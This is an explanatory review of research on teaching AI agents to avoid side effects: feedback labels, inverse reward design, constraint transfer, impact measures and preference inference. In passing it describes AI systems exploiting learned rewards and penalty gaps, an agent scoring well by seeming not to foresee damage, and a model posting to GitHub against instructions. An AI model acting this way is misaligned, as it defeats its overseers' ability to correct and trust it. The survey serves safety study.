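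Some changes cannot disturb the robot's plan. The robot in this example has no information about rugs in its model, so it takes the same route whether or not the rug is there. Removing the rug is safe because of the same gap in the model that would stop the robot from learning about the rug.

The simulated helper in the box-pushing tests, described earlier, had 24 possible changes but never needed to evaluate more than six. In the driving tests, a helper free to try every change avoided the side effects after watching ten runs, with a slack of 25%. A helper limited to four changes reduced but did not eliminate them.

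Agents that learned from feedback did badly in the same tests, but the comparison was uneven. These agents lacked the features they needed to learn what caused the harm. In box-pushing they also had no slack, so they could not take a detour even when they had learned to avoid the rug. The tests show that shaping works where learning is impossible, but not that it works better than learning when the robot has a good description of the room.

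Shaping has a clearer advantage when many agents share an environment. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein simulated between 10 and 300 cars on the same roads. Driving fast through a shallow pothole carried a penalty of 2, and so did filling one, so a repair gains nothing if only one car hits the pothole once. If ten cars hit it, the repair lowers the total penalty by $20 - 2 = 18$. Giving feedback instead would mean supervising every car separately.

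Lowering the speed limit carried a penalty of only 0.5 per pothole, so it would score 19.5 in this example, higher than the repair. The formula penalizes the change to the speed limit but not the passengers' lost time, so only the slack keeps a helper from slowing down the whole city.

The method requires the person to predict the robot's behaviour from a few runs and to have the skill to make the change. Saisubramanian and colleagues also point out that a permanent change may interfere with the robot's later tasks or with other agents, and may cause new side effects. For example, a sheet that protects the rug from boxes might jam a vacuum cleaner. The helper was a program in all of these tests, and Saisubramanian and Zilberstein left the question of whether people would choose the same changes to later work.

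### Blame as a training label

A designer might collect people's reactions to damage, such as whether they blame the robot or think it acted on purpose, instead of asking whether the action was acceptable. Experiments in moral psychology suggest that such reactions would make poor labels.

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, described a company chairman who approves a new programme because it will make money. He knows it will also affect the environment but does not care. Some participants read that the programme would harm the environment, and others read that it would help. According to *The Knobe Effect*, about 82% of those given the harmful version said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of those given the helpful version said he had not helped it intentionally. His knowledge and motive were the same in both versions.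 Later studies found the same asymmetry with other stories, cultures and ages.

"Side effect" has a narrower meaning in this research. Knobe, in *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, defines it as an outcome that the agent knows its behaviour will bring about but does not aim at. The closest match is the robot that correctly predicts dirt on the carpet and drives over it anyway. A robot with no carpet in its model does not foresee the dirt, so its case falls outside the definition. The chairman knows that the effect is harmful, but even the first robot has no information that anybody minds the dirt. People may also judge machines by different standards from humans, so the 82% should not be read as a forecast for robots.

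Psychologists disagree about what the asymmetry means. Laurent, Reich and Skorinko (2020), in *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries*, found that people interpret the question differently depending on the outcome. When the side effect is harmful, but not when it is helpful, they take the question to be whether someone acted intentionally *knowing* that harm would follow. On this account, the answers are weaker evidence about people's concept of intention than they seem.

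Either explanation is a problem for using blame as a label. If the badness of an outcome affects whether people judge it intentional, the label mixes badness with intention, which the designer wants to keep separate. If people interpret the question differently when harm is involved, their answers about harmless and harmful actions can't be compared directly.

Blame would also be the wrong basis for penalizing side effects in planning. If two robots dirty the same rug, one by following its plan and the other because a wheel slipped, the owner may blame only the first, but the cleaning bill is the same. A penalty function based on blame would give the second robot no reason to keep a safe distance from the rug. And if people excuse unforeseen damage, an agent trained to avoid blame could score well by appearing not to have foreseen the damage it caused.

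Approval is a better label because it concerns the action and not the robot's state of mind, but the wording of the question also matters. If the question is "Is this acceptable?", people have to guess what the alternative is. "Would you rather the robot took four more steps and kept the rug clean?" states the alternative and elicits the trade-off that the planner needs.

### Late, inconsistent and unread answers

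Most of the learning methods treat people's answers as truthful, immediate and consistent. The survey respondents had no obvious reason to lie about a wet wall, but work by Laurent and colleagues shows that honest people may still answer a different question from the one the researcher intended. Consistency is harder to assess, because respondents answered each question only once. The survey does rule out the stronger assumption that one person's answers can represent everyone's.

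People often don't give feedback immediately. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn in their overview of side effects that feedback may be delayed, biased or both. Suppose a robot pushes a box over the rug in the morning and mops the kitchen in the afternoon, and the owner complains that evening. If the robot attributes the complaint to its latest action, it will learn to stop mopping and will keep dirtying the rug. The owner can prevent this by mentioning the rug, but not by giving only a thumbs-down.

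The overview also notes that feedback is burdensome when it requires constant oversight or overloads the user. The 30 people who taught a robot arm in the adaptive-feedback study rated their workload at only about 2.3 out of 7, but they had agreed to take part in an experiment. A household robot or a coding agent might ask for permission every day for months. After approving hundreds of harmless requests, a user may begin to approve every request without reading it.

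Routine approval is a worse error than an occasional slip. Random slips go in both directions, so an agent can reduce them by asking again. People who approve routinely always err by allowing actions they would otherwise have refused, and asking them again makes this more likely. If the agent also learns from their answers, it will conclude that the harmful actions were fine.

Routine approval also changes which safeguards work best. In the earlier example, the language-model judge flags 90 of 100 harmful actions and 495 harmless ones. A second look cuts the false alarms to about 50 but misses nine more harmful actions. Suppose the user reads the first 100 requests carefully and approves all the later ones, and that the harmful requests are spread evenly among the harmless ones.

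| | Judge alone | Judge with a second look |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the user | 585 | 131 |
| Harmful requests | 90 | 81 |
| Harmful actions the user refuses | 15 | 62 |
| Harmful actions that go ahead | 85 | 38 |

With a tireless user, the judge alone would be safer, since only 10 harmful actions would go ahead instead of 19. With this user, the judge that asks less often prevents about four times as many harmful actions. The limit of 100 is invented, and a real user's attention would probably fade gradually. To work out how often an agent should ask, a designer therefore has to measure how long people keep reading the requests, as well as how accurately the judge picks them.

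## Whether learned penalties carry over to new objects, states and environments

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues proposed training a penalty for side effects over many tasks and then reusing it, so that people might not have to teach each new robot the same lesson. Their reason was that side effects may be more similar across tasks than goals are. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but both should avoid knocking over furniture, and even a factory control robot should avoid knocking over very similar objects.

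The designer would train the penalty and the task with separate parameters, so that a new robot could keep one set and replace the other. Amodei and colleagues also expected that a penalty known to produce safe behaviour in one task would be easier to establish as safe in others. They suggested a first experiment in a toy world with a new random obstacle course in every run, and ultimately wanted the penalty to transfer to "totally new applications".

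Researchers have since tested parts of this idea. For example, Kim and colleagues' four-legged robot used one learned constraint for ten destinations, but its body and the maze stayed the same. How well a penalty carries over depends on what has changed.

### What can be new

A state may be new only because it combines familiar features in an unfamiliar way. Suppose a robot has pushed boxes over tiles and crossed a rug without a box, but has never pushed a box over the rug. Its description of the state must include both the box and the surface, and its model must predict the effect of the two together. If only the combination does harm, the robot will not learn this from experience with each feature separately.

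A learned penalty can carry over to a new type of object only if the object's description includes features it shares with familiar ones. A penalty for breaking fragile things, unlike one for breaking vases, can cover a glass bowl the robot has never seen.

Saisubramanian and colleagues' penalty for pushing a box over a rug does not depend on the robot's coordinates, so it would work equally well for a rug in another room. But it would not carry over to a task such as mopping, where a robot could soak the rug without pushing a box. A penalty for damage to the rug could cover both tasks.

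The 2022 experiments and most of the simulated tests in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* had so few combinations of features that they hardly tested the penalty model on new ones. Even if a combination makes up 2% of the possible questions, 500 random questions will miss it only about once in 24,000 attempts. An agent that learns from random questions therefore almost never has to predict a penalty for a combination it has not asked about.

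Adding a fourth surface to the box-pushing task would test whether learned penalties carry over. Surface 1 causes severe harm, surface 2 mild harm and surface 3 none. Decision trees usually split such numbers at thresholds, so they would group surface 4 with surface 3 and predict no penalty. If the designer had numbered the original surfaces in the opposite order, the trees would predict severe harm for surface 4.

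### When the deciding feature is missing

Saisubramanian and colleagues also repeated their experiments without the features that determine the harm. The box-pushing model included only whether the robot was pushing a box, and the driving model included only the car's speed, with no information about puddles or pedestrians. A designer could easily leave these features out, because the agent does not need them for its task. Without them, the agents were worse at learning to avoid side effects.

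More feedback cannot repair this. Suppose that rug covers 20% of the cells where the robot might push the box, that pushing it there has a penalty of 10, and that the other cells are harmless. The robot cannot distinguish the cells, so the best it can do is predict the average penalty for a push:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_N \mid \text{pushing}] = 0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 0 = 2$$

A million more answers would only make the estimate of 2 per push more precise. The robot would predict a total penalty of 12 for the straight route, which takes six pushes, and 20 for the route around the rug, which takes ten. It would take the straight route and dirty the rug, and the feedback would have given it another reason to do so.

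The car could avoid every splash by driving slowly everywhere. But if its slack let it drive slowly through only a few cells, it would have no basis for choosing which ones.

Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that the agent may receive conflicting signals when a person approves one push and rejects another with the same description. The agent could return to both places and ask again. If the person gives the same two answers, the description is probably missing a feature that somebody needs to add.

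### The designer who never saw lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes a designer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects the robot to encounter dirt and grass, and she prefers it to stay on the dirt. She does not think of lava, and her training environment has none. If the robot takes her reward function literally, it may later drive through lava.

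The researchers' robot instead treats the reward function as evidence of what Alice wants, and interprets it in the context of the environment she wrote it for. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights she gave to the features, $w$ a possible set of true weights, and $\tilde M$ the training environment. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average amount of each feature that the robot would accumulate in $\tilde M$ by following her reward function. The probability that $w$ is correct is then

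$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is the robot's prior probability for $w$, and $\beta$ represents how good a designer the robot assumes Alice is. $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward function she could have written. A set of weights is therefore likely if, in the training environment, Alice's reward function produces behaviour that scores higher under those weights than the alternatives would have.

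The training environment has no lava, so the amount of lava in $\tilde\phi$ is zero for every reward function the designer could have written. The weight on lava therefore drops out of the fraction, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava may still cross it if it maximises its average score. Suppose each step scores −1, and the robot considers −9, 0 and 9 equally likely values for a lava cell. A route over one lava cell takes 6 steps and a detour takes 10. The lava route scores −6 on average and the detour scores −10, so the robot crosses the lava. In the worst case the lava route scores −15, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use worst-case planning for this reason.

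The method was tested on maps where 5% of the cells were lava. When the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, it avoided the lava reliably. In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature and received 50 noisy numbers for each cell. The method still worked about as well when Alice's reward was a direct function of those numbers. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier had a fair chance of mistaking at least one lava cell for the target. Whitelists have a similar weakness, since an agent can penalise an unlisted change only if its classifier detects it.

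This caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises. For example, it would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because whether an option looks bad depends on what the robot compares it with. A robot that compares options with its starting state tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain. If it instead compares them with the average features from training, it looks for a route like the ones it would have taken in training. Comparing with the training average worked best in the tests, where such a route usually existed, but there might not be one in an unfamiliar house.

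### Questions about second-best choices

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be important. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to choose these questions. In its example, Alice is designing an agent that buys flights. With her reward function, the agent correctly picks a nonstop flight for $7 in the training environment, but she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights. Later the agent buys a cheap overnight flight that she does not want.

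Her choice of the $7 flight does not reveal whether she would prefer an overnight flight for $6 or a daytime flight for $8. The agent therefore asks her to choose between two reward functions, one leading to each of these flights. She picks the one that leads to the $8 flight, which shows that she minds flying overnight. A household robot could also ask whether its owner would rather have a dirty rug or a scratched floor, even if it can avoid both in the owner's current home. The answer would be useful in a home where it could not avoid both.

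The agent looks for the set of reward functions $Q$ that maximises

$$\mathcal{H}[w \mid Q] - \mathbb{E}_{r^*}\,\mathcal{H}[w \mid Q, r^*]$$

Here $w$ is Alice's answer, $r^*$ is her true reward function, and $\mathcal{H}$ measures uncertainty. The first term favours questions whose answer the agent cannot predict. The second subtracts the uncertainty about her answer that would remain even if the agent knew $r^*$, so the agent avoids questions that Alice would find hard to answer consistently.

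The researchers allowed 20 questions in one training environment and tested the result in 100 new ones. Even randomly chosen small questions led to better choices than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers, and selecting the questions helped further. Alice could also answer by setting the weight of one feature while the agent kept the others fixed. The follow-up *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) left out this type of question because of performance problems.

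In one experiment, the true reward depended on how features interacted, but the agent assumed that it did not. The agent became confident and still chose badly in the new environments, while an agent that allowed for interactions did much better. A robot that ignores interactions can therefore be wrong about a new combination of features, such as a box on a rug, without being uncertain about it.

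All the answers were simulated, and the test environments contained the same features as the training environment. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot learn the weight of a feature missing from training, such as lava. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) addresses this by proposing new environments to the designer, chosen for how much they would reveal about the true reward. Alice might then see lava in a simulator before the robot encounters any, but only if someone had included lava among the things the simulator can show.

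### Right predictions for the wrong reasons

A learned reward can predict people's judgments accurately and still lead an agent to do the wrong thing. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict which of two runs was better. For each task, they used 52,326 comparisons made by a program that knew the true reward. They then trained simulated robots to maximise the learned rewards.

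| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, most training runs brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The model learned that moving further in that direction was always better, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and even behind it. The robot entered these unfamiliar states because the learned reward was higher there, not because the environment had changed.

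Tien and colleagues also tested what happens when a relevant feature is missing. When the reward model had no information about the food, success at feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot with the same limited information but the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time. The food information was therefore essential for learning what people wanted, though not for doing the task, as was the surface type in box-pushing.

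Including every available feature can harm performance. In the reaching task, joint speeds happened to correlate slightly with reward in the training data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Removing the irrelevant features greatly improved its performance. Neither larger models nor more data reliably solved these problems, and a penalty for straying from the training data made performance worse.

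The penalties learned by Saisubramanian and colleagues are probably less vulnerable to this. A random forest averages its training labels, so it never predicts a penalty below zero, which would reward the robot for entering a state. It could still predict no penalty for an unfamiliar state, and the robot would then enter that state if it offered a shortcut.

A correct penalty does not guarantee good behaviour in a new environment either. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right during training. Agents can learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin. Similarly, if every vase in training stood by a wall, a robot might learn to keep away from walls and then knock over a vase in the middle of a room. A robot that uses the penalty function to make a new plan in each house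 avoids this mistake if it recognises the vase.

### Moving constraints to other rooms and other bodies

*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) tests transfer directly. It separates the constraint from the rest of the learned reward, much as Amodei and colleagues had proposed. A robot that had learned a constraint for carrying a tray could still carry it safely in environments with an unfamiliar T-shaped object. This is encouraging, though a rule about how to hold a tray may not depend much on what else is in the room. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that researchers should model safety explicitly if they want learned rewards to transfer efficiently to new tasks.

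*ILCL* (2025), which learns constraints on the order and timing of events, tests whether they transfer to new, randomly generated environments. In one task, the researchers moved 10 learned constraints into 10 new environments. In each of the other two, they moved 5 constraints into 4 new environments. They trained a new policy in each environment. They gave every method in the comparison the features on which the true constraint depended, so the tests cover new arrangements of known features but not the discovery that a new feature matters.

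Transfer to a different body is harder to interpret. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) reports that its learned constraints carried over to agents with different bodies or rewards. But *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that such constraints generally depend on how the demonstrator moves.

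In their example, somebody drives through a forest without hitting any trees. A safe driver also avoids states where a crash has become inevitable, such as travelling fast just in front of a tree. Neither these states nor crashes appear in the demonstrations, so the two can't be told apart and the learned constraint forbids both. Control engineers call this larger set of states a *backward reachable tube*. It depends on the car's brakes and steering as well as on where the trees are.

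Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a wall it cannot steer around. If its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 10 metres to stop. A car with brakes half as strong needs 20. A constraint learned from the first car would allow the second to be 15 metres from the wall at that speed, too close to avoid a crash, whereas a constraint learned from the second would only make the first more cautious than necessary. Similarly, a heavy robot that learns from a nimble person may come too close to a vase to stop in time. The results of Anwar and colleagues are compatible with this if their agents could all stop or turn away easily enough that the differences between them didn't matter.

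### Forbidding or allowing what is new

A robot that refused every new combination of familiar features could do very little. Twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, so a robot that had seen 10,000 of them would have seen less than 1%. As long as people can repair any damage, the better default is to allow whatever the learned penalty predicts to be harmless. The robot will sometimes miss a harm that arises only from a combination of features, but a single complaint can correct the prediction wherever that combination occurs.

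Forbidding is the safer default for new types of object because its mistakes do less harm. A robot that needlessly avoids an unfamiliar mat loses a few steps, while one that treats an unfamiliar ornament as harmless may break it. New types of object should also be rare enough for the robot to ask about them. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* uses the opposite default, initially labelling every action safe. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) is closer to forbidding, because it bases a state's safety on how likely the state is to be among those the experts demonstrated. Neither default helps if a classifier labels lava as grass, because the robot then has no sign that anything is new.

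A robot that forbade itself everything slightly unfamiliar could not even enter a new house. Instead, the robot can apply its learned penalty to familiar features and ask only before making changes that would be hard to repair. The same approach applies to a new task in a familiar house, where the old penalty may not cover the new ways of doing damage. A robot that is less agile than its demonstrator also needs wider safety margins, even when every object is familiar, because the constraint it learned is too permissive.

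If the description lacks the feature that determines the harm, the box-pushing robot's learned penalty can only forbid all pushing or allow all of it. Forbidding it is still the better failure, because an owner who sees that the box hasn't moved will want to know why, and may discover that the robot cannot tell a rug from a bare floor.

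## Whether side effects are easier to learn than human values

Much of the work on side effects rests on the hope that an agent needs less information to avoid what people object to than to know what they want. For example, a robot would have to know a great deal about its owner to choose presents for her, but to avoid annoying her it might only need to know to keep off the carpet and leave the door shut.

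The claim that side effects are easier to learn than human values has three versions, each needing different evidence. The first is that people have to give fewer labels, meaning answers, examples or corrections. The second is that errors are safer, because an agent that knows too little about side effects does less harm than one that knows too little about values. The third and strongest is that an agent needs no information about values at all, because it can keep all its effects small.

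### Counting the answers

Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe a room, and the robot has to find out which ones it may change. If the permissions are independent, ten answers are enough. But permission to open one door may depend on whether another is open. In the worst case, each permission depends on all nine other features, which have $2^9 = 512$ combinations, so the robot may need up to $10 \times 512 = 5{,}120$ answers. With 20 features, 20 answers are enough if the permissions are independent, but the worst case takes more than 10 million.

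Learning values gets harder in the same way. If the owner's values are a weighted sum of the ten features, the robot must learn ten weights, each of which takes about seven yes-or-no answers to place on a scale of 100 levels. If every feature can affect the value of every other, the robot may need to learn a complete ranking of all 1,024 states of the room.

| | Answers to learn permissions | Answers to learn values |
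|---|---|---|
| Features independent | 10 | about 70 |
| Every feature may affect every other | up to 5,120 | about 8,770 |

The robot needs fewer answers to learn permissions than values in both rows, but the rows differ much more than the columns do. The number of answers therefore depends more on how much the owner's preferences interact than on whether the robot is learning permissions or values.

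Real permissions fall between the table's rows. If each depends on two other features and the robot knows which two, it needs 40 answers. If it also has to find out which two, it needs about 100, even with ideal questions. A shared rule, such as leaving every door as it was, reduces the number. The claim that fewer labels are needed is plausible for homes where most objections involve only a few features. Most of the experiments described earlier used two or three relevant features or assumed independence, so they provide little evidence about how common such homes are.

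In Turner's argument for whitelists, 12 listed changes are enough to make an agent avoid the other 368, because the agent avoids any change it hasn't learned about. This saves labels, but the agent never learns what people think of those 368 changes, which would still take 368 answers. The argument therefore depends on how serious the agent's mistakes are.

### What a mistake costs

If a robot wrongly learns that its owner likes broken vases and adopts this as part of its goal, it will look for vases to break, whereas a robot that merely lacks a penalty for breaking vases will break one only when it is in the way. More generally, an agent has a reason to seek out errors in its goal, but it exploits a gap in its penalties only if doing so helps with the task. This is an advantage of learning side effects rather than values, though a smaller one for a capable agent, which can find more ways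 to exploit a gap.

Forbidding side effects by default also protects against harms that nobody foresaw. Yudkowsky warns in Arbital's *Low impact* that a list of dangerous changes lacks this protection if the agent becomes able to affect something new.

The protection depends on inaction being safe. Yudkowsky gives the example of an agent told to shut down a nuclear plant. People would want it to take extra steps to prevent a release of radioactivity, even if those steps made its overall effect larger. Similarly, a household robot that turns on a burner may start a fire if it leaves the kitchen because it has no permission to touch the controls again.

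### Keeping every effect small

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, tried to do without a list of harms altogether. They were concerned with very powerful systems, for which people could never finish such a list. Their agent maximises

$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ is the score for its task, $R$ is a penalty for its impact on the world, and $\mu$ sets the weight of the penalty. They put an upper limit on $u$ so that no amount of success at the task could outweigh an enormous impact.

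To measure impact, they compare the world in which the agent is switched on, $X$, with the world in which it never is, $\neg X$. The designers choose millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Let $V_w$ be the values of these measurements in a possible world $w$. One version of the penalty is

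$$R = \max_w \big|\,P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\,\big|$$

This is the largest difference that switching on the agent makes to the probability of any set of measured values. The measurements are included because an agent could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them, so nobody has to care about the things being measured, such as Io.

However, a robot could dirty a carpet without noticeably affecting Shanghai. The designers could add the carpet to the measurements, but then they would again be listing what people care about. The method is therefore better suited to detecting upheavals than to protecting a home.

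Setting $\mu$ is also hard. The designers could start with a high value, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might have no effect and the next might make the agent dangerous, with no safe and useful range in between.

One proposal is to exempt the effects people want, since these are often easier to define than all the possible harms. In one scheme, two agents help aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each calculates one coordinate on the assumption that the other agent is switched off. Under that assumption the laser misses, so the agent's calculation has little impact. With both coordinates, the laser hits the asteroid and deflects it. The scheme works only if neither agent finds out that the other is on.

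### Which changes matter

Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that their actual goal is "no important impact". Moving the US president's atoms slightly to the left is a physical change, but nobody minds it. Arbital's *Value-laden* argues that an agent cannot identify the important changes from physical facts alone. If a cancer drug raises a patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, this probably doesn't matter much, but a 5% rise in serotonin that noticeably alters the patient's mood matters a great deal. A good model of the body could predict both changes without containing any information about which one the patient would mind. Many value systems are compatible with the same biology, and each makes different variables important.

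Yudkowsky nevertheless saw some hope in a broad concept of impact. A library of every possible book takes less information to describe than a library of one particular book, because the second description has to specify the book. Similarly, "any large change" may be a simpler concept than "any change people would regret". An agent could minimize all its effects and ask its operators about those that remain.

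But some large effects are the purpose of the task. If people ask an agent to paint every car pink, they expect drivers to notice, but they do not want the paint to contain tiny self-copying machines. Exempting everything that follows from the paint job would permit the machines, and exempting only the acceptable consequences requires information about values. Yudkowsky thought it might be possible to separate the two cases without that information, but he did not have a way to do it. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, reviewed the existing proposals and still called a formal definition elusive.

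Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that no measure of impact can be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let an agent do useful work. Any two of these are easy to combine. For example, a huge penalty for every action prevents catastrophes without using information about human values, but the agent never acts. One of his examples is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. If people had valued human superiority at games above almost everything else, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. Its physical effects could have been the same, so a measure without information about values would have to allow it in both cases or forbid it in both.

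Shah does not claim to have proved this in general. Turner replied that people easily mistake not seeing how to do something for proof that it cannot be done. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna largely agreed with Shah and said a useful measure independent of values was probably impossible.

The AlphaGo argument is convincing against a measure that has to work for every conceivable set of values. Designers only need a measure that works for the values people actually have, and they can build in some broad human concerns. Doing so means accepting that the agent needs some information about values, but it may need far less than a full account of them. Yudkowsky also suggests using impact only to rank questions, so that the agent asks its operators about its largest effects first. The measure then doesn't have to separate good effects from bad ones.

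### What behaviour alone cannot settle

If an agent needs some information about values, it might get it by watching people. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that observation alone is not enough. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes any biases. Even if the agent already knows what the person would do in every situation, many combinations of reward and planner fit. Here are four explanations of someone who always walks around a rug:

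| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| A clean rug | Sensibly, most of the time |
| A dirty rug | By picking what serves her wants worst |
| Nothing in particular | By a fixed habit, whatever she wants |
| To take exactly the steps she takes | By doing whatever is most rewarding at once |

More observation cannot rule out any of these four, because they all predict the same behaviour everywhere. Mathematically, for any reward function and any behaviour, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function, such as one that ignores the reward and always behaves that way. Without further assumptions, an agent also cannot limit its losses, because whatever policy it follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the greatest regret possible.

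Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A program that already contains the behaviour needs only a few extra lines to produce the habit explanation or the one about exact steps, so both are close to the shortest possible. Turning the sensible explanation into its opposite only requires reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back. Preferring the simplest explanation therefore can't distinguish a woman who wants a clean rug from one who wants a dirty rug but acts against her own wishes.

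The sensible explanation is probably longer than the habit explanation, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, seeing irrelevant numbers changes how much people offer for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer, but they don't prove it. Their result also depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since somebody could invent a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest.

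A penalty is a negative reward, so the result also applies to side effects inferred from behaviour. Scobee and Sastry's method can infer that a walker was avoiding the lawn only because it assumes that people usually choose routes with higher rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* and conclude that they must come from somewhere other than the observations. They do not think the situation is hopeless, because people constantly judge what others want and often agree, which means that people must share some assumptions of this kind.

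Asking for permission also requires assumptions, but fewer. The switch robot assumes that its user means what she says and that leaving things as they are is acceptable. It does not need a theory of why she walks around rugs or how she overprices chocolate. The theorem gives no reason to think that objections are easier to infer than wants, but an agent that treats side effects as forbidden by default can work while inferring less about both.

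### Learning one person's preferences across many tasks

Even somebody who always chose perfectly would reveal little in a single task, because many preferences could lead to the same choice. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore consider an agent that works for one person through a long series of tasks. In their example, a car receives a reward for parallel parking, but its owner also expects it not to box in other cars. The owner judges each task by

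$$Y = \theta_\star + R$$

where $R$ is the known reward for the task and $\theta_\star$ is a background reward that never changes. Here $\theta_\star$ covers courtesy, safety and anything else the owner cares about in every task.

The agent starts with all the background rewards it considers possible and encloses them in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension for each unknown number. For each task, it proposes the plan that would be best if the centre of the ellipsoid were correct. If the plan falls short of the best one by more than $\epsilon$, the owner is surprised and demonstrates what she wanted. Her demonstration rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the agent draws a smaller one around the rest. The volume falls by a guaranteed proportion each time, and the agent never rules out rewards very close to the true one, so the surprises must eventually stop. With $d$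 unknown numbers, the total is at most

$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}$$

however many tasks there are and whatever order they come in.

For ten unknown weights and $\epsilon = 0.1$ on the paper's normalised scale, the limit is about 1,065 surprises. If the agent instead needs a separate value for each state of a room with ten yes-or-no features, $d$ is 1,023 and the limit is about 15 million. As in the earlier count, assuming that features contribute independently greatly lowers the limit. These are worst-case figures and the algorithm may do much better, but Amin and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has a worst case with at least on the order of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ surprises.

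An agent that can design its own tasks learns much faster. Amin and colleagues describe tasks in which the owner chooses, in every state, between staying there and moving to a reference state. By adjusting the task rewards, the agent can halve its uncertainty about every state's reward with each demonstration. After seven demonstrations it would know every reward to within 0.01, although each demonstration has to show what the owner would do in every state.

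The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The background reward stays the same, lies within known limits and simply adds to the task reward.
- The agent knows the task reward and how the environment works.
- The owner notices every loss greater than $\epsilon$.
- Her demonstrations are optimal.

The last condition is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say cannot be learned from observation. In the main version, the owner also examines a plan's expected value, so she could in principle object before the car moves. Amin and colleagues extend the method to an agent that acts first and receives a single demonstrated run after each mistake. The limit on the number of mistakes is then larger by a factor of roughly $1/\epsilon^2$.

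The method does not distinguish between what the owner wants and what she objects to. It saves labels because her preferences carry over from one task to the next, as Amodei and colleagues hoped a side-effect penalty would. Side effects would be easier to learn only if they depended on fewer unknown weights than the rest of her values. The saving could then be large, because the limit grows a little faster than the square of the number of weights, $d$. Reducing $d$ from ten to five lowers the limit from about 1,065 to 270.

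### Models that have already read about people

Language models learn a great deal about human preferences from text before anyone gives them a label, which raises the question of whether an agent needs a separate measure of impact. In an older exchange in the comments on *Low impact*, one commenter, apparently Christiano, proposed that an agent should predict whether people would call a change problematic and avoid changes that they would. Suppose the agent can learn which changes are big but not which are important, and 1% of big changes are important. A reasonable learner would do at least as well as one that gave every big change a 1% chance of being important, so the commenter argued that the agent would lose nothing by learning people's judgments directly. The commenter also thought that machine learning had a better record than hand-written definitions.

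Yudkowsky doubted that people could check such an agent's predictions. Ten checkers who each did 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones would get through 440 items a day, so nobody would look at a catastrophic change that the agent ranked 1,000th on its list of concerns. He also worried that a concept learned from examples would fail in unforeseen ways once the agent had new options, and he preferred a measure that people understood.

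Language models strengthen the case for learning which side effects matter. A model trained only on biology would have no information about whether patients mind a change in serotonin, but ordinary text contains many complaints about mood and few mentions of thyroid-stimulating hormone. The same text also covers what people want, so a model can learn to predict their values too. Learning either one then needs fewer new labels, which weakens the contrast between side effects and values.

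The household tests by Lu and colleagues partly support this. The best model met most of the safety conditions it was told about but missed many hazards when it had to find them itself, so it may have struggled more to notice hazards than to know what people object to. Yudkowsky's concern about new options still applies, since good predictions in familiar scenes are weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. A model can also predict an objection without respecting it, as OpenAI found when its model posted to GitHub against instructions.

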